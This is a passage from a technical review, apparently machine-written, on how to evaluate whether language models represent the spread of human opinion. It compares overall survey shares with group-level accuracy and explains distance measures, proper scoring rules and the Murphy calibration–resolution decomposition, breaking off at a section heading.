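# Matching the overall distribution of opinions versus knowing who believes what: how to evaluate pluralism in language models

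## What it means for a model to represent a spread of views

A large language model writes text one piece, or token, at a time, computing the probability of every possible next token. People ask these models questions that have no agreed answer, on subjects such as religion or immigration, and survey researchers use the models as stand-ins for human respondents. Both uses raise the question of whether a model's answers reflect the disagreement among people. Researchers call the goal of reflecting this disagreement pluralism, or pluralistic alignment, and usually test for it by comparing a model's answers with opinion survey results. A model can do well in such a comparison and still be wrong about which people hold which view.

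In a hypothetical population, half the members belong to group A, where 90% agree with some statement, and half belong to group B, where 10% agree. Across the whole population, 50% agree, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The 50% figure is one of the population's *overall shares*, the fractions of everybody who give each answer. Statisticians call these shares the marginal distribution. The 90% and 10% come from *conditional distributions*, the shares of answers among people with a given characteristic or history, in this case membership of a group. The *joint distribution* gives the share of the population with each combination of group and answer. Here, 45% are in A and agree, 5% are in A and disagree, 5% are in B and agree, and 45% are in B and disagree. Adding these figures across groups gives the overall shares, and dividing a group's figures by its size gives its conditional distribution.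 The overall shares alone don't determine the other distributions, because an even split overall is compatible with 90% agreement in A and 10% in B, with 50% in both, and with 10% in A and 90% in B.

Joint distributions also cover combinations of answers. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who wants to know how many people have both credit-card debt and a car loan. The share of people with each debt does not determine how many have both. Suppose that in the invented population, a second statement has the same overall and group shares of agreement as the first. Based on the overall shares alone, the fraction of people who agree with both statements could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. The group shares narrow the range to between 40% and 50%. Narrowing it further requires records of the same people responding to both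 statements.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Much of the field takes its vocabulary from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which defines three ways a model could be pluralistic.

*Overton pluralism* means the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, in several responses or in one that combines them. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Such a model would set out both positions on the statement that divides groups A and B, and would still do so if the split were 70 to 30.

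*Steerable pluralism* means that the model can, when asked, answer faithfully from a stated perspective, such as that of a cultural group, a school of philosophy or a single value.

*Distributional pluralism* means that the model's answers vary in the same proportions as those of a chosen population G. Formally, for any prompt, the model must be "as likely" to give each response as G is. To match the whole invented population, the model should agree half the time.

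The distributional definition does not depend on who within G gives which answer. The table below compares four imaginary models that are each told a person's group and then answer for that person.

| Model | "Agree" for members of A | "Agree" for members of B | "Agree" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Flat | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Caricature | 100% | 0% | 50% |

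All four satisfy the definition for the whole population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make the same point in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of the field, using two groups that agree at rates of 80% and 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates matches the overall shares but is off by 60 percentage points in each group.

Whether a model passes depends on the choice of G. If a researcher applies the definition twice, once with group A as the population and once with group B, only the accurate model passes. The definition therefore tests knowledge of who believes what only as finely as the chosen populations divide people. But it does not specify which populations to choose, and Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population should be for a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Even testing each group separately does not check whether a model knows which tenth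 of group A disagrees.

Steerable pluralism comes closer, since the flat and reversed models clearly fail it. The caricature is harder to judge. It always agrees when it speaks for group A, which matches the group's majority view, but whether this is faithful depends on how the evaluator measures faithfulness. Sorensen and colleagues note that when a model is asked to take a population's perspective, members of that population may still disagree with each other.

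How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. The flat model estimates the total vote in a referendum as well as the accurate one does, but its estimate of how group A would receive a policy is badly wrong.

### Surveys as the source of human answers

The early tests took their human answers from existing opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked US adults in its American Trends Panel. They compared nine models with the US public and with 60 demographic groups. The poll files list each respondent's answers beside that person's demographic details, and Santurkar and colleagues added these up into what they call "marginal opinion distributions", one for the public and one for each group. A group's distribution counts only its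 members' answers, but it is still a total that doesn't show which member gave which answer.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries. Their set, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They compared the model with each country's average answers and concede in a footnote that such averages hide a great deal of variation within a country. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA were both still in use in 2026. Wu and Xiao use the individual records behind OpinionQA to test combinations of answers that cannot be worked out from the published totals.

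### Getting a distribution out of a model

A pollster obtains shares by counting people. With a model there is nobody to count, and researchers have used several substitutes.

The oldest way to measure a model's spread of views is to read the probabilities it gives to the answer options. Santurkar and colleagues showed a model the question with lettered options, took the probabilities it assigned to "A", "B" and so on as the next token, and rescaled them to sum to one, excluding refusals. But these probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options, especially in models tuned on human feedback. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model that Durmus and colleagues studied gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it in the surveys.

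Another way is to ask the model the same question many times and count the replies. This can fail for the same reason. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests to Llama-3.3-70B for a flight destination produced two different destinations, while a single request for a full list with percentages produced 35. A variant is to ask for many answers in one reply, such as thirty letters in a row, and count those.

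The most direct method is to ask the model to state the percentages. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared this with option probabilities and with runs of thirty answers. The first test used a biased coin, and the prompt gave the probability of heads, so the model had nothing to estimate. The probabilities of the tokens "H" and "T" were still far from the given value, while runs of thirty flips and stated percentages came much closer. The order was similar on real survey questions and book preferences. For GPT-4, the stated percentages put on average about 23% of the answers on the wrong options, compared with 28% for the runs of thirty and 55% for the raw option probabilities. Assigning every option an equal share would have misplaced 36%. The models in that comparison are old, but *SimBench* (2025) also found stated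 percentages clearly better for every instruction-tuned model it compared. It kept token probabilities only for base models, which have had no such tuning.

A model can describe a population's answers well without its own answers varying as the population's do. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three open-weight models to predict the opinions of particular countries on the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the option with the highest token probability, which is the one the model would give if it simply answered. Stated percentages and token probabilities were about equally good at identifying a country's most common answer. The stated percentages did better in how evenly they spread over the options, but this advantage needs careful interpretation. When one model was not told to speak for any country,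 Mongolia was the second-closest match to its stated percentages among 66 countries and regions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolians' answers being spread almost evenly across the options, so that any fairly flat set of percentages will resemble them.

The choice of method therefore changes what a claim about distributional pluralism means. Stated percentages are evidence of how well a model describes a population, while option probabilities and repeated samples are evidence of what its users would receive. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these as interchangeable, and the 37% figure seems to support their warning.

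In *persona prompting*, the researcher describes a person to the model, asks it to answer as that person, repeats this for many descriptions and averages the results. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) credits the original version, "silicon sampling", to Argyle and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 backstories based on real survey respondents. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) used thirty personas for each demographic group. The model gave a percentage for every option as each persona, and the group's simulated share of an option was the simple average of the thirty personas' percentages.

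Persona prompting can be combined with any of the other methods, and the choice of method affects the results. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) simulated 32 million responses with ten open-weight models and eight ways of obtaining an answer, then scored the results both person by person and as averages over subpopulations. Forcing the model to pick one option matched individuals best on most of the surveys, while having it state percentages best matched subpopulation shares. A researcher who chose a method by one of these tests could easily pick the wrong one for the other purpose.

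Persona prompting ties each answer to a described person, so a researcher could check whether the right simulated people agree, which a single set of percentages for the whole public doesn't allow. Averaging the answers discards that link. With fifty personas from group A and fifty from group B, the accurate, flat and reversed models all average 50%. Lee and colleagues say they aim to approximate group-level responses, not to replicate individual behaviour.

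### Whose answers count as the target

Wu and Bodhwani give some idea of which target researchers usually choose. They collected 70 works available by 14 October 2026 and classified those that state both a kind of pluralism and a human population to measure it against. Only 29 qualified. Because a paper can test more than one thing, these yield 38 entries:

| Kind of pluralism | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
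|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 7 | 17 | 14 | 38 |

Of the 18 distributional entries, 13 target a whole population or a country. If groups A and B made up a country, such an evaluation would check only the overall 50%. The 14 subgroup entries are more specific, but the counts do not show whether a subgroup means, for example, all women or women under 30 with a degree. A single coder classified the entries, and the authors present the counts as describing only their own collection, not the field.

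The table has no column for individuals. It leaves out six works on individual preferences because Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization as a related but separate subject. They argue that predicting one user's preferences does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population, nor does matching a population show that it suits any one user. Both points are sound, but they leave no natural place in the scheme for an evaluation that predicts the views of every member of a population and measures how often those predictions match each person's actual views.

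### Forecasts and how to score them

Such an evaluation needs a way to grade a percentage against a single person's answer. A *probability forecast* assigns a probability to each answer a person might give, before the answer is known. A *scoring rule* then gives the forecast a numerical score based on the actual answer. One widely used rule is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of "agree" and y is 1 if the person agrees and 0 if not, so lower is better. Another is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability forecast for the actual answer.

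Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that the expected score is best when the forecast matches the true probabilities. For members of group A, a forecast of 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. A forecast of 100% gets 0.10 and a forecast of 50% gets 0.25, so exaggeration and hedging both worsen the expected score. Plain absolute error, |p − y|, lacks this property. Under it, the accurate 90% forecast has an expected score of 0.18 and the exaggerated 100% forecast gets 0.10, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

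Wu and Xiao point out that the probability that a particular person agrees is a different quantity from the share of a population that agrees, and that only data can show whether a model's probabilities match the frequencies. Scoring forecasts person by person tests this. Over the whole invented population, the accurate model has an expected Brier score of 0.09, the caricature 0.10, the flat model 0.25 and the reversed model 0.73, although all four have the same overall shares.

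## Matching the overall shares of answers

Most published evaluations report a distance between the survey's shares and the model's. Three distances are common.

*Total variation* adds up the differences option by option, ignoring their signs, and halves the sum:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

Here p(y) is the human share of answer y and q(y) is the model's share. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the fraction of the model's answers that would have to change for the shares to match.

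*Wasserstein distance*, or earth mover's distance, also depends on how far answers would have to move to make the shares match. On a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", moving an answer to the next option counts as one step, and moving it across the whole scale counts as several. The distance is the smallest total movement that makes the shares match. Researchers often divide it by the length of the scale so that it also lies between 0 and 1.

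*Jensen–Shannon divergence* measures how far each set of shares lies from their midpoint, m(y) = (p(y) + q(y))/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/m(y)) + ½ Σ q(y) log₂(q(y)/m(y))

It too runs from 0 to 1. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, and the abbreviation "JSD" can stand for either.

Suppose 50% of people oppose a proposal, 25% are unsure and 25% support it. Two models both put opposition at 30%, but assign the missing 20 points to different options.

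| Model | Oppose | Unsure | Support | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 45% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.039 | 0.20 |
| Second | 30% | 25% | 45% | 0.20 | 0.039 | 0.40 |

Only the Wasserstein distance separates the two models, so it is the natural choice when the options have an order. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, uses it for opinion questions and switches to total variation for answers with no order, such as things people read besides books. Jensen–Shannon divergence also suits unordered options, and it rises steeply when a model leaves out a rare answer. With two options, cutting one from 5% to zero produces a divergence about fourteen times as large as cutting it from 50% to 45%, although total variation is 0.05 in both cases.

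The choice of distance measure can change which method looks best. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 727 US adults rate moral scenarios and compared several ways of getting a distribution from a model. For Qwen-3-32B, asking for percentages did slightly better than repeated sampling by total variation but clearly worse by Wasserstein distance.

### Five predictors with the same overall shares

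None of these distances can detect errors that cancel out across groups. Five predictors illustrate this for the population with 90% agreement in group A and 10% in group B. Four behave like the accurate, flat, reversed and caricature models described earlier. The fifth, the muted predictor, gets the direction of the difference between the groups right but understates its size.

| Predictor | "Agree" in A | "Agree" in B | "Agree" overall | Overall distance | Average total variation within groups |
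|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.40 |
| Reversed | 10% | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Exaggerated | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Muted | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0 | 0.30 |

The overall distance is zero for all five, whichever of the three measures a researcher uses, although person-by-person scores tell them apart.

The general rule behind the table is an inequality. Let group g make up a fraction w_g of the population, with human shares p_g and model shares q_g. The overall shares are the weighted sums p = Σ w_g p_g and q = Σ w_g q_g. Then

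TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_y |Σ_g w_g (p_g(y) − q_g(y))| ≤ Σ_g w_g · ½ Σ_y |p_g(y) − q_g(y)| = Σ_g w_g TV(p_g, q_g)

The middle step holds because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. The overall distance is therefore at most the average distance within groups, a property called joint convexity. Wasserstein distance also has this property, because any way of moving answers within the groups is also a way of moving them for the whole population, so the minimum movement needed for the whole population can't be greater. Jensen–Shannon divergence has it too, but its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, does not. The overall Jensen–Shannon distance can exceed the plain average of the group distances, though never the largest of them.

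The inequality gives only a lower bound on the average error within groups. If a model predicts that 80% of the whole population agree, it is off by 0.30 overall, and its average error within groups must be at least 0.30 however it divides the 80% among them. If it predicts 50%, it has no overall error, but its average error within groups could be anything from 0 to 0.90. A large overall error therefore proves that the model is wrong about at least one group, but we can conclude almost nothing about its accuracy within groups from a small one.

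This holds only if the groups don't overlap and together cover everybody, a point Wu and Bodhwani also make about combining groups, and if the model's overall figure is the weighted sum of its group figures. If a researcher asks a model separately about the whole public and about each group, the answers may not add up, and then the researcher can't conclude anything definite about the group answers from even a large overall gap.

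### Scoring each subgroup

Scoring each group's shares separately catches the four wrong predictors, but it can still miss errors within a group. Suppose everyone in the older half of group A agrees with the statement and 80% of the younger half do. A predictor that returns 90% for every member of A has zero distance for the group but is off by 10 points in each half. A predictor that swaps the two halves' shares also has zero distance but is off by 20 points in each. The inequality applies to group A just as it does to the population.

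A researcher could keep dividing respondents into smaller groups until each held one person, but the groups would be too small to measure shares reliably long before that. A share near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and about 11 points with 20, so even a model that predicted the population's shares exactly would appear to be wrong in a group of 20.

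*Beyond the Mean* (2026) shows both why subgroup scores are needed and how small samples limit them. It recomputed the fit of its best survey simulator within subgroups. Lin's concordance coefficient, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.85 for the full sample to 0.40 among conservatives and 0.69 among the oldest respondents. Because the subgroups were small and the uncertainty wide, the paper treats these gaps as only suggestive.

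Even an accurate average of a model's errors across groups can hide what kind of error it makes. *Population Fidelity* (2026) constructs three groups with average attitudes of 4, 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale, then compares three hypothetical models. The first gives every group the pooled answers, the second exaggerates the differences between groups, and the third swaps the answers of two groups. All three reproduce the pooled distribution exactly and have nearly the same accuracy across the groups.

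### Describing a group and simulating it

Meister and colleagues were already scoring groups in 2024, using total variation averaged over questions and over groups such as Democrats, Republicans, men and women. They found that asking models to state percentages worked better than other methods. When models had to produce thirty answers instead, the error rose by 9% for GPT-3.5 and by 44% for Anthropic's Opus. Part of this increase comes from the small number of answers, because even thirty draws from the true human distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

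They also had crowd workers guess the shares for US opinion questions and for a new set of questions about which books people would like to read. The workers' average error was 0.25, and GPT-4's was 0.20. Meister and colleagues did not find this encouraging, because people are poor judges of what the other political party thinks, and nobody would replace a survey with such guesses. The book questions also exposed stereotypes. Models playing Democrats said they were "very unlikely" to read a book 13% of the time, while actual Democrats said so 33% of the time. Showing a model the group's actual answers to five similar questions reduced the error considerably.

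Newer models still describe the distribution of opinions better than they simulate it. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-5's total variation distance on moral scenarios was 0.54 with repeated sampling and 0.27 with stated percentages. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) report that whether a model describes better than it simulates depends on its training. They compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. For the simulation test, each model gave free-text interview answers, which another model sorted into the survey's options.

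| | Total variation when simulating | Total variation when stating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 0.25 to 0.27 | 0.22 to 0.28 |
| Post-trained models | 0.37 to 0.46 | 0.19 to 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.14 |
| Equal share for every option | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Base models were clearly the better simulators, but by this measure they barely improved on giving every option an equal share. Their advantage over that baseline was much clearer in Wasserstein distance, so their errors tended to fall on neighbouring options. The base models had at most 32 billion parameters, and Grief-Albert and colleagues could not test whether the pattern holds for the largest models, whose developers do not release base versions.

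### Training models to match the shares

If models describe distributions better than they produce them, developers can try to reduce the gap by training. Jo fine-tuned the small model Llama-3.2 1B on about 1,500 Pew questions, using a loss that is lowest when the model's probability for each option equals the share of the public that chose it. On questions the model had not seen, training lowered the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Flattening the untrained model's probabilities by one fixed amount lowered the distance to 0.17, so a good part of the gain came from correcting overconfidence.

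The training carried over better between closely related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions. In a second experiment, the model learned to match the frequencies of short answers from the game show *Family Feud* somewhat better, but as a side effect it lost its ability to write creatively. Jo concludes that the effects of such training are hard to predict.

Jo's training target is one set of answer shares per question. It doesn't reward a model for predicting which respondents gave which answer, so all five predictors would do equally well on it.

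Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each answer it produces, can favour exaggeration, as plain absolute error does. If 90% of group A agrees with a statement and the model earns one point for matching a randomly chosen member, always agreeing earns 0.90 points on average, while agreeing 90% of the time earns only 0.82. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) find in *MaD-RL* that GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, concentrates a model's outputs on a single type. Their alternative rewards the model for bringing the mix of its outputs closer to a chosen target.

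*Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) applies a similar idea to survey answers. The method estimates how often the model gives each answer, compares these frequencies with the human ones, and turns the difference into a reward for each individual answer. Developers can also add a reward for predicting individuals correctly. The paper says a faithful simulation must reproduce individual answers, population frequencies and demographic differences together.

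Achieving the first two together does not guarantee the third. In the two-group population, the exaggerated predictor matches the overall frequencies exactly and predicts more individuals' answers correctly than a model that predicts agreement 90% of the time in A and 10% in B. Rewarding only accuracy and overall frequencies would therefore train the model to exaggerate the differences between groups. Measuring frequencies separately within each group would penalise this exaggeration.

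### Building the total from groups

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with demographic groups and estimates a country's answers without using any survey answers. For each question, a model picks relevant characteristics from a list covering age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity. The method forms a group from every plausible combination of these, and a model writes several different perspectives for each group. A model then uses each perspective to predict the share of each answer, and the method averages these shares within groups and then across them.

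Wu and colleagues tested this on 28,763 country–question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA. Across four models, the Jensen–Shannon distance to the countries' real answer shares was 12.8% to 24.5% lower than with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages the outputs of models trained on different communities' texts. The result also held with Wasserstein distance for the ordered questions.

Errors in the groups can cancel, so these country scores alone would not show that the groups are right. Wu and colleagues therefore scored the groups as well. They used individual survey records to find respondents with matching characteristics and calculate their real shares for 79% of the modelled groups. The rest were in countries without public records. With one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance was 0.267 for groups and 0.211 for countries. Writing only one perspective per group raised these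 to 0.381 and 0.314, so the method improves the group estimates too. The distances are probably higher for groups partly because some errors cancel in the country totals, and partly because the records are noisy, since a narrowly defined group may have few respondents.

Another result from Wu and colleagues suggests that accurate group shares are not the only reason the totals are accurate. If every group's shares were correct, weighting the groups by their true sizes would give the right total. But in most of the tests, weighting all groups equally worked better than weighting them by estimated size. They found that larger groups tended to have larger errors, which would explain this. Their size estimates were also rough, because they multiplied separate figures for age, religion and other traits as if these were unrelated.

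### Comparing models with the pooled human answers

A low distance is hard to interpret without knowing how well a simple guess would do. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, which they are unlikely to have seen in training. The experiment asked 52 people in their twenties how they would shop for instant noodles under 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift for one of three brands. The models answered the same questions using profiles of the respondents.

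Moon and colleagues compared the models with a constant predictor that pools the human answers from all 12 promotions and repeats that distribution for each one. On the number of packs people would buy, this baseline's average Wasserstein distance was 0.641. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, did worse, at 1.467. The models tended to adjust the average quantity to the promotion, but their answers were far too alike. Qwen3-VL-8B came closest to the human averages, yet its Wasserstein distance was 1.810.

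On the choice of brand, however, the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, beat the pooled answers, with a Jensen–Shannon score of 0.014 compared with 0.074, so it had captured real differences between promotions. On whether people would buy noodles at all, the pooled answers again beat every model, and four models predicted a purchase under every promotion.

A single distribution for all the promotions is hard to beat here for two reasons. It is based on the human answers, which someone hoping to replace a survey would not have, and the promotions changed people's behaviour only modestly, as Moon and colleagues acknowledge. The result on quantity also comes from one small sample, so it is weak evidence about models in general. But it shows why a model's distance should be reported alongside a constant predictor's. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether the model has learned anything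 about the differences between conditions.

### Coverage of open-ended answers

Prompts that ask for stories or ideas have no fixed list of answers, so researchers have measured how much of the range of human writing a model's texts cover. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) converts each text into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. *Coverage* is the fraction of human texts with at least one model text within a set distance. The *in-boundary rate* is the fraction of model texts with at least one human text within that distance.

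In their example, four people suggest uses for a rope: two mention lassoing cattle, one a swing and one a belt. A model suggests a lasso, a swing and a lash. Its coverage is 3/4, because it missed one of the four people's answers, the belt. Its in-boundary rate is 2/3, because nobody suggested one of its three answers, the lash.

Yang and colleagues tested five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on uses for everyday objects, lists of unrelated words and Harry Potter fan fiction. The models' average coverage was 35%, 39% and 47% respectively, while a second human sample of the same size covered about 89% on each task. Yet at least 94% of the models' texts on each task lay within the human range, slightly more than for the second human sample. The models wrote plausible texts from a narrow part of that range and missed unusual human texts most often. The size of the gap depends on how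 close two texts must be to count as a match, but the models' coverage stayed below that of the second human sample at every threshold they tried.

Coverage does not depend on how often a model gives each kind of answer, although Yang and colleagues present it as a measure of distributional pluralism. A model that agrees with a statement 99 times and disagrees once has covered both views. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), a study of generated book reviews, measures Overton pluralism by coverage of the topics in human reviews and uses a separate Jensen–Shannon measure for the frequencies. With persona prompting, Gemini-2.5 covered 98% of the topics and GPT-4 at most 63%.

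Both studies pool the human texts before making the comparison, so a model's coverage would stay the same if two communities of fans exchanged all their stories.

### When overall shares are enough

Some users need only the overall shares. Jo gives the example of a Californian voter who wants to know how the state will vote on a ballot measure. The same is true of a shop deciding how much to order or a journalist estimating a poll result. Testing a model on group differences would measure something these users don't care about.

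In such cases, asking a model directly for the overall shares may also work better than simulating people. Dillion and colleagues compared both approaches on 36 questions about family life, using survey data from 32 countries that was published after the models' training ended. When Llama-3.3-70B stated percentages for all the countries together, its total variation was 0.24. When it was given thousands of real respondents' demographic profiles and its answers were added up, the total variation was 0.37, and its answers correlated only weakly (0.28) with those of the people described. GPT-4.1 reached 0.13 when asked for percentages.

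The overall shares are enough only while the mix of people stays the same. If higher turnout raises group A to 60% of voters, the true share of agreement rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. The correct predictor gives 58%, the exaggerated one 60%, the muted one 52%, the constant one 50% and the reversed one 42%. An election forecaster who must account for turnout therefore needs each group's share of agreement, even though the final forecast is a single number.

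## Calibration and resolution as parts of a proper score

Scoring forecasts person by person separates the five predictors of the previous section, but a single score doesn't show what a predictor gets wrong. A poor Brier score can mean that the predictor can't tell people apart, or that it can but assigns them the wrong probabilities. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score so that these two failures appear as separate terms. Weather forecasters have used the split ever since, but Pohle found in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) that it was still little known in statistics and economics.

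### Deriving the three terms

To derive the split for a yes/no answer, we group people by the forecast they receive. Suppose a fraction w_k of people receive the forecast p_k, and a fraction q_k of those people agree. The overall rate of agreement is then ȳ = Σ w_k q_k.

A person who agrees has a Brier score of (p_k − 1)², and a person who disagrees has p_k². Among everyone who receives the forecast p_k, the average score is therefore

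q_k(p_k − 1)² + (1 − q_k)p_k² = p_k² − 2p_k q_k + q_k

Adding and subtracting q_k² turns this into

(p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k)

The first part is the squared gap between the forecast and the actual rate. The second part remains even when the forecast equals the rate, because people with the same forecast still give different answers. Averaging over all the forecasts gives

Brier = Σ w_k(p_k − q_k)² + Σ w_k q_k(1 − q_k)

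The last sum equals ȳ − Σ w_k q_k². The variance of the rates around their average is Σ w_k(q_k − ȳ)² = Σ w_k q_k² − ȳ², so the same sum also equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σ w_k(q_k − ȳ)². Substituting this gives Murphy's result:

Brier = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σ w_k(q_k − ȳ)² + Σ w_k(p_k − q_k)²

or, in words, Brier = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

*Uncertainty* depends only on the population. It is highest, at 0.25, when people split evenly, and zero when everyone gives the same answer. *Resolution* measures how much the actual rates differ between groups of people who receive different forecasts, and higher resolution lowers the score. The *reliability term* measures how far the forecasts are from the actual rates. Its name is misleading, since a high value means poor calibration and zero means perfect. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), which uses the same algebra, points out that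 resolution is the variance of the forecasts after replacing each one with the actual rate among the people who received it.

For the population with 90% agreement in group A and 10% in group B, the five predictors score as follows.

| Predictor | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
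| Constant | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Reversed | 10% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Exaggerated | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Muted | 60% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

For the muted predictor, each group's actual rate is 0.4 away from the overall rate, so resolution is 0.4² = 0.16. Each forecast is 0.3 away from the group's actual rate, so the reliability term is 0.3² = 0.09. The score is 0.25 − 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.18.

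The constant predictor is perfectly calibrated, since half of the people to whom it gives a 50% chance of agreeing do agree, but it contains no information about which ones. The overall rate is always a calibrated forecast, as Bröcker (2008) notes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, so a calibration test alone can't show that a model has any information about individuals. Pohle makes this complaint about several standard tests of economic forecasts. He applied the decomposition to professional forecasts of US inflation and growth and found no sign of miscalibration. The forecasts were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one, entirely because they had lower resolution.

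Resolution also can't be interpreted alone, because it depends on how a predictor sorts people into groups, not on the percentages it assigns to each group. The reversed predictor separates A from B as cleanly as the correct one, so it has the same resolution. Its error about the direction of the difference appears only in the reliability term.

### The same split for other scores

Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg (1982) extended the decomposition to every proper score for yes/no answers, and Bröcker extended it to questions with any number of options. To state the general version, let s(p, q) be the expected score of forecast p when the true distribution of answers is q. The *entropy* e(q) = s(q, q) is the expected score of a perfect forecast. The *divergence* d(p, q) = s(p, q) − e(q) is the increase in expected score from forecasting p instead of q, which is never negative for a proper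 score.

People who receive forecast p_k have an expected score of e(q_k) + d(p_k, q_k). Now suppose everyone received the overall shares q̄ as their forecast. The average score would be e(q̄), since q̄ is the true distribution for the population as a whole. Worked out separately for each set of people, the same average is Σ w_k e(q_k) + Σ w_k d(q̄, q_k). Setting the two expressions equal gives Σ w_k e(q_k) = e(q̄) − Σ w_k d(q̄, q_k), and therefore

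expected score = e(q̄) − Σ w_k d(q̄, q_k) + Σ w_k d(p_k, q_k)

The three terms are again uncertainty, resolution and reliability. For the Brier score, e(q) = q(1 − q) and d(p, q) = (p − q)², which gives back Murphy's formula. For the log score, the entropy is Shannon's, H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y), and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)). The formula becomes

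expected log score = H(Y) − I(Y; P) + Σ w_k KL(q_k‖p_k)

Here I(Y; P) is the *mutual information* between the answer and the forecast, the average amount by which learning a person's forecast reduces uncertainty about their answer. It is zero when a method always returns the starting probability, which *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026) describes as perfectly calibrated and uninformative.

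With natural logarithms, the five predictors have these log scores:

| Predictor | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Constant | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Reversed | 0.693 | 0.368 | 1.758 | 2.083 |
| Exaggerated | 0.693 | 0.368 | infinite | infinite |
| Muted | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.226 | 0.551 |

The exaggerated predictor has the second-best Brier score and the worst possible log score. It assigns zero probability to an answer that a tenth of each group gives. The Brier penalty for each such mistake is at most 1, so these mistakes add at most 0.10 to the average. The log penalty is −log 0, which is infinite, so a single such person makes the average infinite. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) excludes the log score from some of its results for this reason.

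The log score changes sharply when slightly less extreme forecasts are used. At 99% and 1%, it is 0.470, better than the muted predictor's. At 99.9% and 0.1%, it is 0.692, almost the same as the constant predictor's, while the Brier score stays at about 0.10 throughout. Both rules are proper, so both put the correct predictor first, but they can rank the others differently, as Bröcker also warns. An evaluator who thinks it a serious error to predict that an existing minority doesn't exist has a reason to prefer the log score, but must then decide how to treat a model whose forecast is 0% after rounding.

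### Grouping loss

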